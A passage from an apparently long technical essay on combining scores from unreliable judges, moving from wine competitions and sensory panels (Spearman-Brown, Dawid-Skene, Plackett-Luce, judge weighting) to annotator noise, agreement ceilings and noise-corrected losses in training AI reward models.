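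*Application of Rasch Analysis in Sensory Difference Testing* (Ariakpomu, 2025) used Rasch models with trained and untrained panels in three studies of food products. The models combined ratings of several attributes into one measure of how much the products differed, and the results closely matched direct ratings of overall difference. The models also identified assessors who were too lenient, were too severe or used only part of the scale. But because the model gives each item a single quality value, it will fit judges with stable but unusual tastes badly, just as it does careless judges.

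### Agreement about attributes and agreement about quality

Calibration works best when judges score something whose cause doesn't depend on their opinions. A panel leader can dilute a rancid oil to half its strength and check whether the tasters notice, but can't lower a story's quality by a known amount. Olive oil grades largely avoid this problem because they depend on defects and on whether the oil has any fruitiness, so an extra virgin oil may be delicious or merely free of faults.

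*Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* states plainly that trained assessors cannot determine which product is best, although managers often want to know this. Assessors can measure relevant attributes, but the company still has to test the product on consumers before launching it.

Training judges to agree about quality can also replace their taste with a convention. In Leder and colleagues' data on abstract art, personal taste far outweighed shared taste, so two judges' scores would correlate at only about 0.19. If training replaced everyone's personal taste with a single rule, such as "reward complexity", that affected scores just as strongly, the correlation would rise to 0.73. The judges would look better calibrated, but their scores might predict other people's enjoyment no better than before, or worse.

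Programmes that label data for AI use checks similar to the olive oil ones. Gold items are tasks with a predetermined answer that organisers hide among the ordinary ones, much like reference oils. Organisers also repeat some items, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' first check. In calibration rounds, annotators label the same outputs and then discuss their differences.

Gold items work well for plain faults, which any careful reader should notice, but badly for close calls. Suppose a developer admits only annotators who match at least eight of ten gold choices between good stories. An annotator whose tastes are unrelated to those of the person who set the answers will pass about 5% of the time, however consistent she is, so the test would mostly select people who share that person's taste.

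Repeated items avoid this bias because they compare an annotator only with herself. Calibration rounds help annotators agree on what "original" or "coherent" means, but discussing which story is better may teach them to predict the group's answer. A developer can therefore record each annotator's preference before any discussion, and keep a separate group of readers who never attend the rounds. If the trained annotators increasingly agree with one another but not with those readers, they are probably learning a convention.

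## Combining the scores of unreliable judges

Even a well-trained panel gives each item several scores, which the organiser usually averages. How much averaging helps depends on the number of judges and how closely they agree.

Suppose each judge's scores have a variance of 1 and any two judges' scores correlate at r. Shared taste then has a variance of r, and everything particular to one judge (personal taste and occasion noise) has a variance of 1 − r. In an average of k judges, shared taste keeps its full variance, but the rest shrinks to (1 − r)/k. Two separate panels have only shared taste in common, so their averages correlate at:

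r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The earlier figures for agreement between panels come from it. The square root of its result is the correlation between one panel's average and shared taste. The table uses Ashton's mean consensus of 0.34. Its last column gives the chance that a panel ranks two random wines in the same order as shared taste does, assuming that scores follow bell curves.

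| Judges | Correlation with shared taste | Chance of ranking two wines correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 90% |

The first few judges help most. Going from one judge to five raises the correlation with shared taste by 0.27, while the next fifteen add only about 0.1. Since shared taste here includes any context bias the judges share, even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that the panel is measuring quality.

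Averaging also reduces the error in points, by a factor of the square root of the number of judges. If each judge's repeat scores have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, which is Hodgson's median, the average of four judges has a standard deviation of 3.6/√4 = 1.8. A 95% interval around that average still spans about 7 points, while the range from Silver− to Silver+ spans about 4. Narrowing the interval to 4 points would take 13 judges. Even then, the interval would only reflect how much the same judges' scores might vary if they tasted another glass of the same wine, and a different panel's scores could also differ because of personal taste.

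Lawless and colleagues (1997) provide a check on the theory. Their six judges had a mean reliability of 0.53, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.90. The formula predicts at most 0.87 for the average, if the judges' stable opinions were identical, and 0.83 if they agreed only as well as Ashton's judges. The result is compatible with either prediction, because the study had only 14 wines and the 95% confidence interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.71 to 0.97.

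Averaging judges' scores makes them more repeatable only if the judges share some taste. If they shared none, averaging would cancel out their stable opinions as much as their noise, and the result would be no more repeatable than a single judge's scores. This might be why Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines but less clearly for whites.

### Standardised scores

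A plain average gives more influence to judges who use a wide range of scores. Suppose two judges each give wine A 88 points and wine B 86, while a third gives A 70 and B 80. B has the higher average, 84 to 82, although two of the three judges prefer A.

Standardising removes this advantage. The organiser takes each judge's score for a wine, subtracts that judge's average score, and divides by the standard deviation of that judge's scores. If the standard deviation is 2 points for the first two judges and 10 for the third, each judge's preference counts as one unit, and A wins. That is the better result if the third judge habitually uses a wide range of scores, but not if she found a serious fault in A.

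De Nicolò and Dubois tried this on data from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, a French competition in which juries of five scored 124 dry whites and 340 dry reds. They averaged each jury's standardised scores and converted the results back into points:

new score = competition average + competition standard deviation × average standardised score

Every jury's wines then have the same average score. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.88 for whites and only 0.70 for reds. If the top quarter of the whites had received medals, switching to the new ranking would have moved 8 of the 31 medals to other wines.

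These changes were probably improvements for the reds. The juries' average scores for their reds ranged from 81.4 to 91.0, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If equally severe juries had received wines at random, the standard deviation would have been less than 1 point. But if an organiser gives one jury a flight of excellent wines, standardising removes the advantage those wines deserve.

De Nicolò and Dubois also treat the smaller spread of the standardised scores as a reduction in risk for producers. The standard deviation fell from 3.2 to 2.4 points for white wines and from 3.6 to 2.7 for reds. This is weak evidence of better scores, because averaging standardised scores reduces their spread whenever judges disagree. If the judges had agreed less, the spread would have fallen further and the scores would have seemed even less risky. The size of the fall implies an average correlation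 between judges on the same jury of about 0.43 for whites and 0.46 for reds.

### Medals based on significant differences

De Nicoló (2024), in *Wine ratings and commercial reality*, asked whether a wine with 91 points is significantly better than one with 89, and sorted a single panel's wines into classes according to the answer. The later work with Dubois extends the method to many juries. It starts with the least significant difference, the smallest gap between two wines' averages that would be statistically significant:

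least significant difference = t × √(2v/n)

Here v is the variance of the judges' scores that differences between the wines do not explain, n is the number of judges, and t is a constant close to 2. With five judges and a v of 2.5, the difference is about 2 points. The average difference across juries at the Citadelles du Vin was 1.9 points for whites and 2.1 for reds.

The organiser divides every wine's score by this difference and drops the fraction. With a difference of 2 points, scores from 90.0 to 91.9 all become 45, so those wines belong to the same class. Wines in the highest class receive Gold, those in the next Silver and those in the third Bronze.

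When De Nicolò and Dubois gave Golds to wines with the top 5% of standardised scores, 6 whites and 17 reds won Gold. With the new classes, only 1 white and 6 reds did. The medal totals stayed at 31 for whites and 85 for reds, so most of the former Golds became Silvers.

The method is stricter about Golds but still uses sharp cutoffs. With classes 2 points wide, wines with 89.9 and 90.1 points receive different medals despite a meaningless difference in score. To meet the medal quota for white wines, De Nicolò and Dubois used a difference of 1.65 points, even though this was smaller than the least significant difference in eight of the nine juries.

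### Weighting the steadier judges

An organiser can also give more weight to judges with less random error. Bodington cites a rule, derived by the statistician William Cochran in 1937, that weights each judge in proportion to 1 divided by the variance of her errors. Suppose one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and another's have one of 4. Their variances are 4 and 16, so the first judge gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%. The weighted average's error has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The plain average's is 2.2, which is worse than using the first judge alone.

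Weighting judges can easily do more harm than good when the organiser has little data from which to estimate their variances. Suppose she has four triplicates per judge, as at the State Fair, and two judges are in fact equally noisy. About one time in ten, she will by chance give one of them at least 3.4 times as much weight as the other. On average, her weights will increase the error variance of the combined score by 11% compared with equal weights. If the judges' true standard deviations were instead 2.9 and 4.3 points, perfect weights would reduce it by 14%, and estimated weights by less.

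Cochran's rule would also give all the influence to a judge who scores every wine 85.

Without replicates, an organiser might measure how far each judge's scores are from the panel's average, but this treats an unusual taste as an error. At the 1976 Judgment of Paris, Michel Dovaz's scores for the white wines had an average correlation of 0.27 with those of the other eight official judges, the lowest of the nine. Weighting judges by agreement would give him little influence. Yet his scores correlated at 0.65 with Pierre Bréjoux's and 0.68 with Pierre Tari's, so he may have belonged to a minority with a different taste. With only ten wines, the pattern could also be due to chance.

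Some competitions exclude outlying scores. The rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine drop any score more than seven points from the jury's average. Suppose five judges give a wine 92, 91, 91, 90 and 80. The average is 88.8, so the rule removes the 80. This raises the wine's score to 91.0, enough for a Gold instead of a Silver. The correction is right if the fifth judge was careless, but if she was the only one to notice a musty smell, the rule has discarded the panel's best judgement.

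*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about removing judges. It compared two ways of using a limited set of labelled examples with panels of language-model judges, and found that calibrating the whole panel's verdicts usually worked better than dropping the least accurate judges. In a taste domain, the labels would themselves have to come from people.

### Rankings and the Judgment of Paris

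The Plackett-Luce model avoids differences in scale by using only the order in which each judge ranks the items. It extends the Bradley-Terry model from two items to many. Each wine has a positive strength, and the strengths add up to 1. The probability that a judge ranks a wine first equals its strength. Her second choice is drawn from the remaining wines with probabilities proportional to their strengths, and so on down the list.

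If wines A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30. An analyst chooses the strengths that make the full set of judges' rankings most probable.

Bodington applied the model to the ten white wines judged in Paris. In his table, Chateau Montelena, the Californian wine that officially won, ties with the French Meursault Charmes at 130.5 points, although other sources give the Meursault 126.5. Montelena's scores ranged from 3.0 to 18.5, according to Wine Gourd's *issues when aggregating wine scores* (2025), while the Meursault's lowest was 12.0. If the judge who gave Montelena 3.0 had given it 12.0, it would have won by 9 points in Bodington's table.

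The Plackett-Luce model puts the Meursault, a French wine, first with a strength of 0.27, and Montelena second with 0.24. Bodington concludes that the Meursault was the most likely winner, but these strengths give a judge only a 53% chance of preferring it to Montelena. His significance test shows that the judges did not prefer all ten wines equally, which is much easier to establish than a difference between the top two.

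Rankings limit the effect of one extreme score, because last place counts the same whether the judge gave the wine 3 points or 11. But they discard information about how strongly she disliked it. Bodington acknowledges this and adds that the model needs further adjustments for noisy ratings, small panels and judges of unequal reliability.

### Estimating the verdicts and the judges together

When judges choose between categories, such as "medal" and "no medal", an organiser can use a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has a correct label, and estimates those labels and the judges' accuracy at the same time. It works in four steps, of which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for the second and third:

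1. Give each item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with those labels, and record how often she gives each verdict to items of each kind.
3. Use these records to recalculate the probability of each label for each item. The probability is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the probability that each judge would give her actual verdict if that label were correct.
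4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first says a wine deserves a medal and the others disagree. If half of all wines deserve medals, the probability that this one does is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the probability that it doesn't is proportional to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The wine therefore has an 80% chance of deserving a medal, although two of the three judges voted against it.

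The organiser can work out these accuracies from how often the judges agree. A judge's edge is twice her accuracy minus 1, so someone who guesses has an edge of 0. The three judges have edges of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If they make mistakes independently, and equally often on good and bad wines, then twice the rate at which two judges agree, minus 1, equals the product of their edges. The accurate judge therefore agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. From these rates, the organiser can calculate that the accurate judge's edge is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time.

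This calculation needs a lot of data. In a sample of 50 wines, there is about a one-in-three chance that the two weaker judges would agree on fewer than half of them, and the formula would then involve the square root of a negative number.

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) found that the full method also performs poorly with small samples. Ahn had panels of five language models rate texts, then measured how well their combined ratings correlated with human ratings. The table shows the average correlations for 30 random panels that each rated samples of 50 items.

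| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.442 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.501 | 0.703 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.518 | 0.718 | 0.442 |

On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method must estimate a 25-cell table for each judge. AGORA, Ahn's alternative, needs only five numbers per judge. Four are thresholds between ratings, as in the Rasch models that sensory scientists use, and the fifth measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality. Dawid and Skene's method beat the plain average in Ahn's main panel when it used all the available items, which ranged from 360 dialogues to 19,725 translations.

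With 50 items, even AGORA was barely better than the plain average. Its advantage was larger when judges differed widely in how well they agreed with the rest of the panel. An organiser can calculate these differences from the scores alone before deciding whether weighting the judges is worthwhile.

Dawid and Skene's method identifies accurate judges by their agreement with the estimated labels, and estimates the labels by giving more weight to accurate judges. Hume's critics raised the same difficulty about true critics and good works, and more data would not solve it. If most of a wine panel rewards sweetness, the method can label sweet wines as good and rate the judges who prefer balance as inaccurate.

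### Judges who influence one another

Most of these calculations assume that judges make errors independently, but judges at some competitions discuss their scores. According to De Nicolò and Dubois, panels at the Decanter World Wine Awards finalise scores through discussion. Discussion may help if one taster points out a fault the others missed, but it also spreads mistakes.

If the errors of any two judges correlate at c, the error variance of the average of k judges is one judge's error variance multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)c)/k. With Hodgson's figure of 3.6 points for one judge's error and a correlation of 0.3, the average of four judges has an error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 if their errors were independent. Adding more judges could not bring the error below about 2.0 points.

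Dependence between judges also makes a panel's verdict look more certain than it should. Suppose half of all wines deserve medals, and each of five judges is right 70% of the time. If all five independently vote to give a wine a medal, it has a 98.6% chance of deserving one. If four of them followed the first to speak, the chance is 70%.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that for some kinds of dependence between judges, a method that assumes independence keeps making mistakes however many judges are added, even if each judge does better than chance. A method that models the dependence correctly can approach perfect accuracy. But an organiser has to learn the pattern of dependence from data, which is hard when a panel meets once and tastes ten wines.

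The Paris judges talked while scoring. The two whose scores correlated at 1.00 also had the highest average correlations with the rest of the official panel. A method that infers accuracy from agreement would therefore probably rate both as accurate, even if one had largely copied the other. Recording each judge's score before any discussion is simpler than correcting for this problem afterwards.

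### The wine that nobody loves

Even with independent judges and plenty of data, the combined verdict may favour an item that no judge likes best. Suppose five judges score wines A, B and C at 95, 85 and 70, and five others score them at 70, 85 and 95. B wins with an average of 85, against 82.5 for A and C, although every judge prefers another wine.

Rankings don't help here. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to these judges' rankings gives B a strength of 0.41 and each of the other wines 0.29. The model therefore gives B a 41% chance of being a judge's first choice, although none of the ten judges ranked it first. It has a single strength for each wine, so it cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes.

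Such compromises may suit the public even less than they suit the panel. Wines Vines Analytics' *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?* describes research from the University of California, Davis, in which consumers liked a wider range of wines than experts did. Counting first choices would give A and C five votes each and B none. B is sensible if an organiser has to serve everyone the same wine, but an organiser who can serve two wines should choose A and C.

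## What a reward model can learn from noisy verdicts

A wine panel reduces noise by having several judges score the same wine. AI developers often collect only one verdict on each preference pair, so a reward model has to average over different pairs that share a feature. If most readers like lively dialogue, a few careless verdicts among thousands will hardly change how the model scores it.

### Random errors

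Suppose that a careful reader would prefer output A to output B with probability p, and that each verdict has the same probability e of coming out the wrong way round. A then wins either because the reader prefers it and makes no error, or because she prefers B and makes one:

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose a fraction p of people prefer one output to another, and each verdict has a probability e of being flipped. The preference measured in the data, p', is then given by p' − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). If e is 0.2, a 70% preference appears as 62%, while an even split stays even. As long as e is below one half, errors pull the measured preference toward 50% without reversing it, so enough data will show which output people prefer.

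Learning from noisy verdicts requires more labels. Establishing the direction of a 70% preference takes about three times as many labels when the error rate e is 0.2 as when there are no errors, and about 30 times as many when e is 0.4.

Errors also shrink large differences more than small ones, so a reward model that ignores errors can rank stories wrongly. Suppose e is 0.2 and, on the Bradley-Terry scale, story A is truly 2.1 points better than story C, while story D is 2.0 points better than C. Annotators compared A with C directly, but they compared D and C only through story B, which is one point worse than D and one point better than C. With plenty of data, a Bradley-Terry model that ignores errors places A 1.02 points above C. It estimates each one-point step as 0.57, which places D 1.14 points above C and therefore wrongly above A.

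*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses training on flipped labels, including when the error rate depends on the example. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) concludes from such theoretical work that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

### The agreement ceiling

Even a perfect reward model will seem to make mistakes if people test it against noisy labels. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator independently has the same probability a of choosing the more popular output. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which gives:

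a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 70% of the time, the best possible predictor, which always names the more popular output, will match a random annotator's label 82% of the time. At 60% agreement, it will match 72% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on half of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They agree 75% of the time, and the best predictor is also right 75% of the time, since it can only guess on the coin tosses. The formula would give a ceiling of 85%. These two cases are the extremes, so for any mix of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling lies between the raw agreement and the figure from the formula.

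In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats that as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.7%. But the ceiling for predicting one expert's verdict could be as high as 83%, so the model may have more room to improve than the paper's bound implies.

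In *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, annotators chose among three labels, and any two of them agreed 71.7% of the time. Assuming that all items are equally difficult, the paper calculates an accuracy ceiling of 83.9%. As a check, it shows that the same assumption correctly predicts how often all three annotators agreed (59.0%). But this check doesn't rule out a much lower ceiling. Both agreement figures would be the same if annotators were unanimous on 48% of the items, equally likely to choose either of two labels on 39%, and guessing among all three on 13%, but the ceiling would then be only 72%.

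More votes per pair give a better idea of how difficulty varies. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared each pair of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Their votes imply that two designers agreed about 58% of the time.

| Vote | Observed | If all pairs were equally hard | If every pair were unanimous or a toss-up |
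|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% |

The observed votes are much closer to what equal difficulty would produce, so the highest achievable accuracy in predicting one designer's choice is probably nearer to the formula's 69% than to 58%.

Zhu and colleagues report a different ceiling, 74.1%, which is the average share of the five designers who voted with the majority. This measure overstates their agreement because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would average 69%. (The paper gives 62.5%, but the vote probabilities in its appendix imply 69%.) A second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that the predictor is always right about the clearer votes and guesses on the 3-to-2 splits. This is not a strict limit either, because if all pairs were equally hard, a predictor that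 knew the more popular design would match the majority of five about 83% of the time.

The reward model trained on these votes judged 61% of the pairs correctly, and only 65% of the unanimous ones. Disagreement among the designers can hardly explain the errors on unanimous pairs, so the model must have had other problems, perhaps too few examples or too crude a description of the images.

A ceiling estimate is safer when it uses different annotators from the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups for this reason. If a model still scores clearly above the ceiling, the paper treats the score as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than of superhuman performance.

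### Models that beat their own judges

If all pairs are equally hard and annotators agree with each other 70% of the time, each annotator picks the more popular output 82% of the time. A perfect model always picks it, so the model matches only 82% of the labels but can be more consistent than any of the people who trained it. Psychologists studied this possibility long before reward models existed.

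*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who judged from personality questionnaire scores how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologists and their formulas against those diagnoses.

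| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula for a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula for that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula | 0.43 |

The formula did better than the psychologist in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted each formula on only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still did better 72% of the time.

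An identity called the lens model equation shows where the advantage comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

formula's accuracy = G × Re

Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the judge. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained, so it includes any skill the judge has that a linear formula misses. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula that predicts her judgments therefore has an accuracy of 0.31 (G × Re). She lost about 0.07 of accuracy by departing from that formula and gained about 0.05 from skill it missed.

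Averaging the 29 psychologists had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove. It also lost a little of their real skill and did slightly worse than the average. By the same reasoning, a reward model should improve more on a single annotator's verdicts than on the average verdict of a large panel.

Later reviews found the same pattern in many other tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, while formulas based on their judgements averaged 0.64. Many of these were laboratory tasks. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only realistic decisions in which the judges received no feedback. The formulas were again better overall, but results varied widely. In one study, where students estimated people's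 IQs from inkblot tests, the formula's correlation with the true IQs was 0.19 lower than the students'.

Formulas also had a larger advantage when researchers checked them against an objective outcome than against another person's judgement or a test score. In a taste domain, every check is a person's judgement, so these reviews probably overstate the gain a developer should expect.

A rival explanation is that the judge contributes very little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear formulas with random weights can outperform real judges, provided that each predictor points in the right direction. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* extends the case to formulas that weight every predictor equally. If that is why Goldberg's formulas outperformed the judges, his result is stronger evidence that simple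 formulas work well than that a model can extract wisdom from a judge. Nobody has a list of eleven numbers that each reliably predict a better novel, so a reward model for fiction may not have the same advantage.

Under both explanations, a formula removes only the errors that vary at random from case to case. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, the formula will repeat it more consistently than they do.

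### Correcting the training loss

Goldberg's formulas had 11 weights, too few to memorise hundreds of ratings, but a reward model can have billions, enough to fit individual mistakes. If the model can fit a pair separately from the others, the ordinary loss keeps pushing the score of the item labelled as preferred further above the other's without limit, even if the label is wrong.

Label smoothing is an old way to limit this. It treats each label as slightly uncertain:

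loss = −(1 − s) log P(winner preferred) − s log P(loser preferred)

With the smoothing parameter s at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the winner a 90% chance, or a lead of 2.2 points, so a single label cannot push the scores further apart than that. This makes the model less overconfident, but it doesn't undo the effect of errors, because smoothing shrinks a preference exactly as a flip rate of s would. If errors have already reduced a 70% preference to 62%, smoothing reduces it to about 60%, which is further from the truth.

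A noise-corrected loss tries to recover the loss that clean labels would have produced:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded winner − e × loss if the other had won] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e, the share of labels that are reversed, is 0.2, and the model scores the truly better output two points higher. The correction changes the loss for a correct label from 0.13 to −0.54 and the loss for a reversed label from 2.13 to 2.79. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this correction to DPO in 2024.

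The correction is right on average, but it makes individual losses more extreme, so a small dataset can give erratic results. The loss for a recorded winner also keeps falling below zero as its lead grows, which rewards a flexible model for memorising labels. A developer can avoid that by putting the flip formula inside the Bradley-Terry model instead:

P(A recorded as winner) = e + (1 − 2e) / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

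With e set to 0.2, this version puts stories A and D back in the right order. No single label can add more than 1.6 to the loss, so a few badly wrong labels have little influence.

Both corrections need an estimate of e, which can come from repeated items if annotators' real preferences are stable and their errors are independent. An annotator who gives the same answer 68% of the time would have an e of 0.2, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ashton's averages imply a similar rate, 67%, for wine judges. But a judge is more likely to reverse a close choice than an obvious one, so using one value of e for every pair is only an approximation.

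### Giving reliable annotators more influence

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate a separate error pattern for each annotator. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), works in four steps:

1. Use a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each annotator's accuracy and the most probable verdict on each pair: A, B or a tie.
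2. Remove the pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie.
3. Measure agreement on each remaining pair, counting accurate annotators' votes more heavily. The measure, s, is 1 minus the entropy of the weighted vote. It is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
4. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how strongly agreement affects the weight.

Suppose five annotators are equally accurate and λ is 1. A unanimous pair then gets a weight of 0.88, a 4-to-1 vote 0.64 and a 3-to-2 vote 0.51. The weight never falls below one half, so this last step only mildly reduces the influence of disputed pairs. Removing ties has a larger effect. In MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, simple voting classed 12% of the pairs as ties, while RGPO classed 29% as ties.

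The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Huang and colleagues trained on MultiPref. Each figure is the percentage of wins against an older GPT-4 model on an automated benchmark.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
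| RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| RGPO without estimated reliability | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without the loss weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |

Estimating reliability accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the loss weights did little or nothing to improve on ordinary DPO.

Huang and colleagues also tested RGPO with another base model, a second dataset and two variants of DPO. It improved results in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly, and slightly worsened them in the other four. The largest improvement was with SimPO, one of the DPO variants. Training Llama on the second dataset with SimPO reduced its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised the score to 26.1%, which was still far worse than not training on that dataset's labels.

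The study used models of at most 8 billion parameters and judgements of helpfulness, not taste. The second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated the first labels on all pairs as one person's, the second labels as another's, and so on. Some MultiPref annotators received very low reliability scores mainly because they had labelled few pairs. Like other methods that infer accuracy from agreement, RGPO would tend to penalise unusual tastes.

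In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replaced disputed verdicts instead of reducing their weight. Each AI-generated video had scores from four annotators, which counted as consistent if all four matched or if one differed from the others by a single point. Scores were inconsistent for 29% of the videos on how well the action matched the request, and for 43% on the quality of the motion. The researchers trained a model on the consistent videos, used it to rescore the others, and then trained a reward model on both sets.

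This is close to Goldberg's idea of replacing judges with a model of them. With the new scores, the reward model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% on action and from 65.7% to 71.7% on motion. But the test had only about 100 pairs of videos, so the gains are roughly two and six more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The rescoring also assumes that what people agree about in easy cases should settle the disputed ones, so the new scores hide disagreements that come from differences in taste.

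### Absolute scores and pairwise choices

Pairwise choices cancel out an annotator's generosity, but two 2026 studies found that absolute scores trained better reward models.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained two image reward models from the same starting model. For the first, annotators scored single images from 1 to 5, and the model learned by minimising the squared difference between its scores and theirs. For the second, annotators chose between two images, and the model learned from their choices using the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers then trained an image generator with each reward model and found that the one based on absolute scores led to images with finer texture and fewer visible flaws.

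Their explanation is that an absolute score measures how good an image is, while a choice shows only which of two is better. Scores also provide more comparisons, because 100 scored images can be paired in 4,950 ways, whereas 100 choices cover at most 100 pairs.

The evidence is thin, however. Xu and colleagues illustrate the comparison with example images but give no measurements. They say it isolates the effect of the training method, but the two sets of labels differed in other ways. The scored images came from prompts based on portraits, and the annotators who scored them were told to look for artificial smoothing and repeated textures. Annotators who chose between images first considered whether each one matched its prompt, and only then looked at texture and beauty. The generator may have produced better textures because its reward model learned from people who were looking for flaws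 in texture.

Zhai and colleagues compared pairwise training with training on absolute scores as the labels became noisier. Accuracy fell substantially with pairwise training and less with absolute scores. They suggest that noisy scores can reverse the order of two videos and so mislabel the pair, while a model fitted to each score separately is less affected. They report the accuracy results only as a graph. Because they derived the pairs from scores, the results do not show what would happen if annotators compared two videos directly.

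Most of the other results that seem to favour pairwise methods concern how the model makes its prediction rather than the kind of label people gave. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that a model trained on choices with the Bradley-Terry formula can still score a single image. Other models need to see both images at once.

Zhu and colleagues tested this difference with the same pairwise labels. Their model was right 58.3% of the time when it scored each design separately and 61.1% when it looked at both together. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving scenes, accuracy was 91% with separate scoring and 95% with comparison. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, the model's separate scores correlated with human ratings at 0.42 and its comparisons at 0.55.

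| Study | What it compared | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Kinds of human label | Absolute scores, judged from example images |
| Zhai and colleagues | Training on scores or on pairs derived from them | Absolute scores, as noise increased |
| Zhu and colleagues | Scoring designs separately or together | Together |
| *ReinDriveGen* | Scoring scenes separately or together | Together |
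| *TrustRoboReward* | Separate scores or comparisons as the model's output | Comparisons |

Comparing outputs side by side also has drawbacks. *Think Before You Score* (2026) found that models often change their choice when two images swap places, much as human tasters favour the first glass. Comparing every pair among 16 outputs also takes 120 comparisons, while scoring each output separately takes 16 evaluations. The paper's model therefore learns from people's choices but scores each image separately.

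This evidence does not yet justify giving up pairwise labels. They avoid a problem with absolute scores, which is that annotators differ in how generous they are and how widely they spread their scores. These differences matter most when each annotator scores only a few items. A third option is to ask annotators how much better the winner is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that reward models trained on these answers become more cautious when the difference is slight.

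### Errors that correction leaves in place

None of these methods removes a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for length. Suppose the shorter of two stories is 0.5 points better, but readers add a point to the longer one for its length. They will then prefer the shorter story only 38% of the time, however many labels the developer collects. Weighting annotators by reliability could make the bias worse, as it can on a panel that favours sweet wine.

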